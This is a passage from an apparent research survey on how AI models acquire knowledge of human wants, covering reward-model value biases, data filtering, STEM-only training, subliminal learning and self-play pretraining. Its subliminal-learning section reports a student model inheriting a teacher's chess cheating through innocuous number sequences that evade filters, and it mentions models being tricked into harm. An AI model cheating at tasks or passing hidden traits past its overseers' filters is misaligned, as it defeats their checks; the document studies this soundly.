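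Christian and colleagues ask a reward model, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and record the reward it gives to every word on a list, or to every token in its vocabulary. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

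To see whether this was a fluke, they wrote 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They used a word list compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

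The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to these words. It was present in the base models as well as the instruction-tuned versions, so it dates from pretraining.

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between the two families as a reward. Suppose someone trains a model π₁ to earn a reward r without moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

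π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, β sets how strongly training holds the model near π₁, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer. This is the *implicit reward*. It can be calculated for any two models, even if neither came from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

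The raw formula has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 1% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is then log 50, or about 3.9. A meaningless fragment whose probability goes from one in a billion to one in a million gets log 1,000, or about 6.9, though neither model would ever say it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

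½(π₁ + π₂) × log(π₂/π₁).

"Freedom" now gets about 1.0 and the fragment about 0.000003. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the weighted score recovered all ten.

A comparison of the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" question ranked "Freedom" first among the 85,517 tokens the models share and "Love" second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

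They then trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different source, more data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. Qwen, a third model family, had an even stronger bias towards communion than Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with Llama or Gemma. Another developer's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although the method used to train them deliberately preserves more of the original model.

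Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are supposed to predict the same people's preferences, so where they score freedom and love differently, at least one must be wrong. Probably few of the comparisons had much to do with either value, so each model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the base models are now old, but the explanation isn't specific to those models.

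### Does a little explicit data suffice?

Pretraining may already have taught a model so much about human wants that a few explicit statements are enough to steer it toward good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data supports this, because its 3 million tokens could hardly have taught Claude ethics from nothing. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about two million times larger. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs worked nearly as well when they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many of these documents, spread throughout training.

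Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also needed little data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents in which institutions treat concern for animals as part of doing a job well. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained far more text than the questions and answers, so the format may not explain the difference. The model also became more compassionate towards people, although the documents weren't about them. But its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

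If a model can already predict how a kind clerk and a greedy clerk behave, a similarly small amount of data is enough to train it to act like either one. This would explain both why small datasets work and why later training can undo their effects.

Starting earlier may make the choice last. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin, Cyron and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining produces a mixture of all the writers in the corpus, with no character of its own to hold values. They propose rewriting the corpus as the experience of a single "I", so that *Moby Dick* becomes an account of reading *Moby Dick*. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried a more limited version, inserting short first-person reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the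 training data.

One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only at the end. The first followed the constitution better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the second, like models trained without reflections, favoured learning and creativity. The gap on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Adding the reflections only at the end was enough for a model to resist users who try to trick it into helping with something harmful.

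Minder and colleagues post-trained their models only on example conversations, so the early advantage may not last through heavy reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also improve a model's conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and report improvements well beyond the areas they trained on. Such training rewards a model for acting on what people want or need, which a description of good conduct can't do by itself.

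## Could human wants be filtered out of the training data?

A developer who wanted a model to know nothing about human wants could train it on human text after removing whatever reveals them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tried this, but researchers have removed narrower subjects, such as medicine and the biology behind dangerous viruses, with good results. Wants would probably be much harder to remove, because almost everything people write contains some evidence of them.

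### Training only on science and mathematics

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal he called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that its processing stayed within those subjects. Such a model might design a protein without having learned anything about the patients who need it. Hubinger saw safety as the main benefit, since a model that knows little about people should be much worse at tricking them.

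He thought that a system confined to science could still bring huge economic gains and cure major illnesses, but in 2020 he couldn't say how quickly machine learning would improve at science compared with language. AI has since become very good at mathematics, but the leading systems learned from human text first, so their success doesn't show that his version would work.

Hubinger also doubted that the restriction would be enough. A model that reasons only about engineering problems could still design a second model that reasons about people. He expected that the best possible STEM systems would have goals that bring them into conflict with humans, though the restriction might prevent this in practice. Because a STEM AI can't reason about people, it couldn't help align other AI systems with human values. It might even make those systems easier to build without making them safer.

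### What technical text gives away

STEM AI depends on the problems being abstract, and most technical text isn't. Take the source code of an ordinary alarm clock app. It reveals quite a lot about the people who use it:

- Alarms repeat from Monday to Friday by default, so many users have to be somewhere on those days and would rather sleep in on the others.
- A snooze button delays the alarm by nine minutes. People who wanted, the night before, to get up at seven often don't want to when seven comes.
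- An optional setting makes the user solve a sum before the alarm stops. Some users evidently expect to want more sleep and would like the app to prevent it.
- The sound starts quietly, because people dislike being startled, but it plays even when the phone is on silent, because oversleeping is worse.
- A comment in the code gives "take pills" as an example of an alarm's label, which points to a need that users may forget.

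Engineers could delete the comments and rename every variable, so that "snoozeMinutes" became "x7". The code would still contain the number nine and a row of seven switches with the first five on. A model trained only on such code could learn that programs often delay an event by nine minutes, but it would have little to connect the delay with sleep. The users' wants would be implicit in the model at most. It would probably also be a worse programmer, since names and comments explain what code is for.

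Mathematical texts vary in how much they reveal about human wants. A word problem in which a shopper compares two discounts makes sense only if she wants to pay less. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't involve anyone's wants, but the amount of work on factoring large numbers partly reflects people's wish to keep messages secret. Kumar and Garrabrant write in *Thoughts on Human Models* that puzzles reveal more about people when someone has tuned them to encode human problems.

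Medical text often states what people need without stating what they want. A guideline on high blood pressure specifies which patients need a drug and may not mention whether they like taking it. But reports of drug trials usually count the people who dropped out and give their reasons, such as dizziness, so a model could learn from them why a patient might stop taking a drug. The choice of research topics can also reveal wants, since research on hair loss, for instance, has more to do with what people want than with what they need.

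### What filters can remove

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of what was left.

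The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to assess each possible answer on its own. Their scores on unrelated tests didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Several hundred steps are usually enough to undo that kind of suppression.

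However, the filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Filtering pretraining data therefore can't stop a model from using information that a user or a search engine supplies later.

Discarding whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence is relevant. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from training data token by token. A filter like theirs can hide a remark about salmonella in an article about farming and keep the rest. They measured its effect as

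slowdown = C / C₀,

where C is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is what a model trained on unfiltered text needs to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 when they removed tokens and about 30 when they removed documents. It grew with the size of the model.

These models scored about the same as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but not in other subjects. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. But a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one. Probes were less accurate at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. So a filtered model can represent that a text belongs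 to the missing subject even if it has learned very little about that subject.

Besides leaving text out, developers can train a model to be worse at predicting it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a filtered corpus, but regularly added steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a model trained only on filtered data to catch up with an unfiltered model.

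### Why wants are harder to remove

A filter has to recognise what it is meant to remove. This is easy for some kinds of data, such as genomes, which normally come with the name of their species. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model of DNA, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

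Wants have no such label or distinct vocabulary. If a developer used O'Brien and colleagues' two-term rule with a list that included "want", "hope", "please", "buy" and "sorry", the filter would discard a large part of the web. It would still keep "She put the kettle on and looked for a teabag", which implies that she wants tea. To catch that sentence, the filter would have to remove descriptions of what people do, which would leave few stories, conversations or histories.

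The filter would also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and they found that even slightly more errors made filtering much less effective. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

Even a very accurate filter would leave a lot of evidence about wants. Suppose half the tokens in Olmo 3's training mix reveal something about what people want, and a filter removes 99% of them. About 30 billion of those tokens would remain, nearly 300 times as many as Jerpelea's student model trained on, though most would carry weaker evidence.

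Rathi and Radford partly made up for a poor classifier by removing more text. The models lost some ability in other subjects, though larger models recovered much of it from the remaining text. The approach suits medicine because most text isn't medical, so plenty remains even if the filter removes too much. If the filter targeted human wants instead, removing too much would leave something close to Hubinger's abstract problems.

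Filtering is also difficult because a model can work out general facts about wants from many unrelated sources. Details of a virus's genetics, by contrast, appear in few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work out the details from others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this difference is why filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text. They cite two studies in which models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training.

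Information about human wants includes both precise facts and general patterns. A developer could remove the fact that Maya avoids restaurants that fry in peanut oil by deleting a few emails. But a model can learn from almost any collection of human writing that people avoid pain, like to be thanked and prefer cheap things to expensive ones.

Tice and colleagues came closest to filtering for a disposition when they removed text about AI to change how a model expects AIs to behave. Once they had added documents about well-behaved AIs, also removing the ordinary text about AI helped only slightly, and even less after post-training. They concluded that the gain didn't justify the effort. But their filter didn't remove text about people, so the result is little evidence about whether a filter could remove human wants.

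A thorough filter might also make a model much less useful, because users state a want whenever they ask for something. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use an abstract in the prompt because they could still read scientific English. Rathi and Radford's models had lost more, and they almost always failed to use medical words properly when a question contained them. A model with no concept of wanting might handle "I'd like my money back for this kettle" as badly as one of theirs handled bone cysts.

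### Models trained only on code, mathematics or synthetic text

Models can learn to solve some hard technical problems from narrow training data. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) started models from random weights and trained them only on questions and answers, using about 3.2 million pairs in mathematics for some models and about 2.6 million in programming for others. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and a programming model with 14 billion scored 51% on a set of competitive coding problems. Models that first had ordinary pretraining, on 18 trillion tokens, scored 8 to 20 points higher. Pretraining with less than 0.1% of the usual computing power closed up to 84% of the gap.

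A model can become good at competition problems without training on web text. Hassid and colleagues think this kind of training mostly fits a model to the type of problem on the test, so the scores are weak evidence of general ability. The data also still carries human influence, since it is in human language and such datasets often contain solutions written by models that were trained on web text.

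A broader model needs broader text, which contains more about people. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) learned only from synthetic text, totaling almost 80 billion tokens. Their developers generated most of it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Volunteer editors had picked out about 50,000 of these as especially important, and the developers added others on law, medicine and chemistry. They also used thousands of Wikibooks pages, mainly about cooking. The generator varied the kind of user imagined to be asking each question. These choices all reflect what people care about or ask for.

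The 600-million-parameter synthetic-text model beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. It came close to Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model trained on far more data. But it did much worse on tests of the kind of broad knowledge found on the web.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text had notably higher loss. Models trained on one part rephrased web text and two parts original web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on the original alone. But this mixture keeps the human text that a filter for wants would have to remove.

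### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if a developer has a language model write millions of arithmetic exercises and checks that none mentions a person, the exercises could still pass on the model's preferences to another model trained on them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect known as *subliminal learning*.

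Dubiński and colleagues showed that training a student model on a teacher model's unrelated outputs can transfer more than a preference for an animal. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at a chess game produced number sequences, and a student trained on them tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. A filter for suspicious words would find nothing in those sequences.

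*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains how this works. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns roughly the same shift, so it also comes to love owls. The student and teacher must have the same internal directions for the same things, so the effect generally requires both to come from the same base model.

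The effect can also depend on the training method and the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of a student's weights and appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, so it isn't limited to number sequences. But those students were also trained with LoRA, as were Dubiński and colleagues'.

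These results give little reason to expect subliminal learning in a model that starts from random weights and learns from text by a different model. Such a student has no existing representation of owls, or of wanting, for training on the teacher's numbers to strengthen. The experiments also transferred the teacher's own preferences and skills, which are different from its knowledge of what people want. For a developer who hopes to keep that knowledge out, the explicit content of the teacher's text is a bigger concern. A teacher trained on text full of shops and recipes will probably write many arithmetic exercises about discounts and portions unless told to avoid them.

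## What has been trained without human data so far?

A developer who doubts that any filter can remove human wants from training data could use no human data at all. Researchers have used this approach to train systems that play board games better than any person. They have also trained much smaller systems that predict some of the patterns in text, images and DNA without training on any such data. Nobody has yet used this approach to produce a system that can do ordinary work in the human world. Many methods advertised as "zero data" start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of human text.

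### AlphaZero

In 2017 the best chess programs still relied on rules of thumb that grandmasters had refined over decades. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules of the game and a network with random weights. The network takes a board position s and computes

(p, v) = f(s),

where p contains a probability for each move and v is a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero uses these numbers to search through possible continuations, which gives it a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result, z. Training then lowers

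(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Lowering (z − v)² makes the predicted game results more accurate, and lowering −π · log p brings the network's initial move probabilities closer to those from the search. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The game results and the search's move probabilities come from games AlphaZero played against itself.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also rediscovered the 12 openings people play most often. The same method, with a new network for each game, beat leading programs at Go and shogi (Japanese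 chess). DeepMind's MuZero (2019) did about as well without access to the rules, though it still learned from a simulator that enforced them.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that linear probes can decode many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. The study treats a concept as a function that assigns a number to a board position, such as one indicating whether a player threatens checkmate. As with language models, a successful probe shows that a concept is decodable but not that the network uses it.

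AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it must have learned these concepts independently of human players. This fits Wentworth's idea that different learners will find the same useful summaries, at least when they learn the same game. But the overlap isn't complete. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted further concepts from AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four current or former world champions. All four solved such puzzles better after studying examples.

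None of these concepts is about what people want. Suppose a grandfather playing chess with his young granddaughter wants her to win, so he leaves his queen where she can take it. The network would probably register the danger to the queen, but his wish isn't part of the board position, so the network would compute exactly the same numbers if he had blundered. In the games that AlphaZero learned from, both sides always tried to win, so keeping track of what a player wanted could never have improved its predictions.

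His wish might still be implicit in the network's activations, in the loosest sense. Someone who recorded the activations over many of his games could notice that he often loses his queen to one small opponent. But that evidence comes from the positions, and the network has learned nothing that would help interpret it.

The rules of chess cover everything that can happen in a game, but no such rules exist for offices or hospitals. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to extend the method, including Silver, whose company Ineffable Intelligence aims to build general systems that learn from experience.

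### "Zero data" methods that start from a language model

*LongZero* (2026) traces "reinforcement learning from zero data" back to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The language models now described this way learn very differently because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they don't start from random weights.

The algorithm in *Absolute Zero* (2025) requires a pretrained base model. The model invents small programming puzzles, such as working out what input would make a program produce a given output, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. "Zero data" here means that people supplied no puzzles or answers for this stage of training. The model could write programs only because it had already read a great many during pretraining.

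R-Zero trains two copies of the same base model. One copy learns to write questions at the limit of what the other can solve. There is no answer key, so R-Zero treats the second copy's most common answer as correct. The method works best where questions have definite answers, as in mathematics.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to tasks with no single correct answer. They observe that human preference defines quality in such tasks, so they add a third model, the Judge, to score the answers. The Judge is a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers assembled 40 million preference comparisons using human supervision and language models that followed human guidance (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). So this "zero data" method includes a model whose main purpose is to represent what people prefer.

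Chu and colleagues keep training the Judge on pairs of answers, assuming in advance which answer in each pair is better. For instance, they rank an answer that the solver built up from smaller subtasks above one written in a single attempt. With this extra training, J-Zero beat a comparable method by 8.0 points on tasks without checkable answers. It also kept improving for at least ten rounds, while earlier methods got worse after two. Nobody has to compare the answers in the new pairs, but the rankings rely on the researchers' view that the more thorough answer is usually better.

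Methods of this kind also tend to return to human text for knowledge. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own training environments as computer programs. They found it critical to show the model documents from a large pretraining corpus as it wrote them, since a model that plays only against itself can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that earlier data-free methods often did poorly on open-ended factual questions, partly because their data lacked variety. Its method instead trains models to search for information.

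The model therefore starts with whatever the base model had learned about human wants. Training on programming puzzles may change how the model uses that knowledge, but is unlikely to erase it.

### Pretraining from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, did start from random weights. They trained two transformers together. The *generator* writes short computer programs, and the *learner* learns to predict the programs' output one byte at a time, much as a language model learns to predict tokens. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255.)

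The programs run on a *universal Turing machine*, a very simple computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Any process that a computer could use to generate data therefore corresponds to some program for this machine. The programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, and read or write a byte. For example, the program

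+[.++]

adds one to an empty cell and then enters a loop, in which it repeatedly writes the cell's value and adds two. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The instruction to read a byte supplies a random one, so a single program can produce many different sequences. Every string of instructions runs without errors, so even an untrained generator gives the learner something to work with.

It is harder to decide which programs the generator should write. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it when the learner found a program's output hard to predict. But then the generator could earn a high reward by writing programs that output random bytes, which stay hard to predict forever and contain nothing to learn. They chose a reward that depends on what the learner has recently been able to learn:

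r = |∇L(y) · P(θ_half − θ_now)|.

Here y is the program's output and L(y) is the learner's loss on it. The gradient, ∇L(y), shows how a small change in each of the learner's weights would affect the loss. The current weights are θ_now, and θ_half are the weights from halfway through the training so far, so their difference summarises what the learner has learned since then. P scales each weight by its current step size in training. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so the reward is large when the weight changes that would reduce the loss on y line up with the learner's recent progress.

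The generator gets almost no reward for a sequence the learner has already mastered, because the learner's gradient is close to zero. It also gets little reward for random bytes, because the changes they would cause in the learner are unrelated to what it has been learning. The reward is highest for sequences that the learner can't yet predict but that build on patterns it has begun to learn.

The choice of reward matters a lot. In a comparison of models with one million parameters, self-play reduced the loss on ordinary web text to 5.34 bits per byte, although the learner had never trained on any text. Treating all 256 byte values as equally likely gives a loss of 8 bits, and learners trained on randomly chosen programs reached only 7.75. When Cowsik and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward, the loss rose to 10.62, which is worse than with no training.

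### What the self-play models learned

Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tested them on web text, small photographs, speech, melodies, DNA, formal mathematics and computer code. On each kind of data, the loss fell along a predictable curve as they used more computing power, C:

L(C) = E + AC^(−α).

E is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power, A is a constant, and α describes how quickly the loss approaches E. For web text, α was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in published studies of models that trained on text directly. For one way of encoding the photographs, it was 0.145, compared with 0.065 to 0.10. The gap was largest for DNA, at 0.435 compared with at most 0.06.

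A high α means that the loss falls quickly towards E, but E is higher for a model that has never trained on text. The figures therefore don't mean that self-play is a better way to learn English than reading English.

The learners also worked out new tasks from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. Given enough examples, they could reverse a string or look up entries in a made-up dictionary almost perfectly. Adding two numbers took longer. At first the learner guessed common bytes, then tried copying earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half too. Models trained on random programs showed little of this ability.

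Training on random sentences from artificial grammars, a more traditional kind of synthetic data, worked better than self-play for text and code but much worse for images, music and speech. The grammars have the nested structure of language, while self-play can in principle find any structure that a program can produce. By round 512 of training, the generator had written programs for Fibonacci-like sequences and for the powers of three. Cowsik and colleagues found neither among 164 million programs drawn at random.

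These models are tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters each. Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind Centaur, is about 2,800 times larger. They can take in only 4,096 bytes at once, roughly the length of a short article. Nobody knows whether the same trends would continue in a model large enough to be useful, and Cowsik and colleagues think this may require a more expressive programming language.

Some human influence also remains, although no natural data entered the training itself. The researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They added ten shortcuts to the programming language for patterns common in human-written programs. They picked the reward after trying several versions at small scale, and they published a comparison of those versions' scores on natural data.

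The choice of settings can't have given the models much information about people. Suppose the researchers tried ten values for each of the four settings they tuned, or 10,000 combinations. Picking the best one conveys at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, less than it takes to store two letters of text. The shortcuts reflect how people like to program, but a shortcut for setting a memory cell to zero reveals very little about what anyone wants.

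### Universal structure and contingent information

How can a model get better at predicting text without training on any? Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two things that a model can learn from data. *Universal structure* consists of patterns that many sources of data share, such as copying, recursion, and building large structures out of small ones. *Contingent information* consists of facts about one particular world or dataset, such as how to spell "kettle". The researchers add this distinction to a standard formula for a model's loss:

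L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D_c is the effective amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u is the effective amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants (C no longer stands for computing power). Ordinary training on text increases both D_c and D_u. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the D_c term remains as a fixed penalty for having no information about the world, which more computing power doesn't reduce.

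If self-play produces universal structure according to a power law, with D_u proportional to T^η after training time T, then the last term of the formula becomes a constant divided by T^(γη), and the loss falls along the kind of curve that the experiments found. In ordinary training, the terms for D_c and D_u both shrink, and the one that shrinks more slowly eventually determines how fast the loss falls. Because the loss falls at broadly similar rates in both kinds of training, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more text.

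The formula is only a plausible way to describe the curves. The researchers didn't measure D_c and D_u separately. If D_c were zero, its term would be infinite, so they treat it as a constant that differs between datasets. The distinction between D_c and D_u is useful even if the formula is wrong.

Human wants could have been different. People like sweet food, hate to waste money, and care more about their own children than about strangers' children because of how one species evolved and the cultures it developed. A model could learn copying, recursion and arithmetic without learning anything about these wants. Human needs could have been different too, since a creature with a different chemistry might have no use for water or insulin. The lowest loss a self-play model could reach on the customer's letter about her kettle would therefore be higher than if it had learned that people who buy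 broken things want their money back.

If the laws of physics are computable, the space of all programs includes one that simulates the Earth and everyone on it, including what they want. But the generator would have to find that program, and 164 million random attempts weren't enough to find the Fibonacci numbers. Even if it did, nothing would mark that program as the real world among countless others whose inhabitants want different things.

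More plausibly, *having* wants involves some universal structure. Thermostats, chess programs and people all move towards some target and correct for disturbances. A learner that encountered enough such processes might develop a general ability to infer a hidden aim from behaviour, much as the transformers in the belief-state experiments learned to infer hidden states. Cowsik and colleagues didn't test for this. A model with this ability would still have no information about what people aim at, but it might need only a few examples to start inferring it.

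Those examples could arrive after training, in the model's input. Cowsik and colleagues point out that a model with unlimited room for input could in theory learn about any domain that way. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biology missing from their training data when the prompt included a relevant abstract. So a model might finish training with no trace of human wants, then learn about them from its input when a host pastes in six months of emails and asks it to plan a dinner.

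Cowsik and colleagues suggest using self-play to prepare a model for training on natural data. They don't see it as a replacement for that data, because facts about a particular world have to come from that world. When they continued training a self-play model with 24 million parameters on recordings of everyday sounds, it converged after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random weights. Self-play gave a similar head start on photographs and web text, though the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

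### Abstract data before human text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, also used abstract data to prepare models for text. They used grids of cells that change step by step, each according to the states of its neighbours. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. Their grids were 12 cells by 12, and each cell had ten possible states.

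For every training sequence, Lee and colleagues made a new rule by giving a very small neural network random weights. They ran the rule from a random starting grid and discarded the sequence as too regular if a file compressor could shrink it to half its size or less. A language model then learned to predict the remaining sequences, with each two-by-two block of cells as one token. Memorising rules doesn't help because each sequence has its own, so the model has to infer the rule from the grids it has already seen.

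After 164 million tokens of this, the models went through ordinary pretraining on human text, code or mathematics. The preparation lowered their final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6%. Prepared models also reached the final performance of models without it up to 1.6 times faster. The largest model had 3 billion parameters. Scores on reasoning tests rose less consistently. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

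The automata were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model spends its early training on text learning shallow patterns, such as which words tend to be neighbours, whereas it has to infer a rule for every automaton. Most of the benefit lay in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the sequence. Resetting those layers before the text stage did more damage than resetting any others. The prepared models also had 22 times as many components that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token as randomly initialised models. These components help a model copy whatever followed that token last time, so they are a good example of universal structure.

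Even simpler data can help. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models to sort lists, remove duplicates and balance brackets before training them on any text. This *procedural data*, the output of simple algorithms, made up as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of the total training data. The models reached the same loss as models trained without it, using only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics. In a separate test, training on brackets raised a small model's accuracy from 10% to 98% at retrieving an item from a long list. Shuffling the procedural sequences eliminated the improvements on such tests, so the improvements depended on patterns in the sequences and not just on which tokens appeared.

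The two studies differ on which layers hold the useful structure. Jiang and colleagues found that for natural language, the layers that process each position separately mattered more than the attention layers. But Lee and colleagues found that keeping the layers that process each position separately made their models slightly worse at web text. Which layers matter more may depend on the kind of abstract data used.

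Longer training on text may also remove much of the advantage. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. It reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than an unprepared model. But its final perplexity was only 1% lower (11.07 against 11.18), and preparing a model with sorting and similar exercises did no better. The choice of tasks may have favoured the prepared models, because the researchers kept only those on which at least one prepared model reached 80%. The advantage that Lee and colleagues found, however, lasted through 98 billion tokens of text, in a model about twelve times larger.

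All the prepared models still learned about people from human text. Lee and colleagues' largest model trained on about 600 times as much text as automata data. Nobody has tested whether Jiang and colleagues' largest reduction in text would hold for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. If it did, about 3.3 trillion tokens would remain, and they would contain plenty of evidence about what people want.

Lee and colleagues hope that developers will eventually do all pretraining on synthetic data, then use a small, carefully chosen body of text to teach the model what words mean. Human wants would enter through that text, and whoever chose it would have much more control over which ones. It isn't clear that data from automata would be enough for all pretraining. With ten or fifteen states per cell, the benefit was greatest at a moderate amount of data and then levelled off. With only two states, the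 benefit kept growing as the amount of data increased, but Lee and colleagues leave open whether such data could ever replace text.

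## What would a general system trained without human data need?

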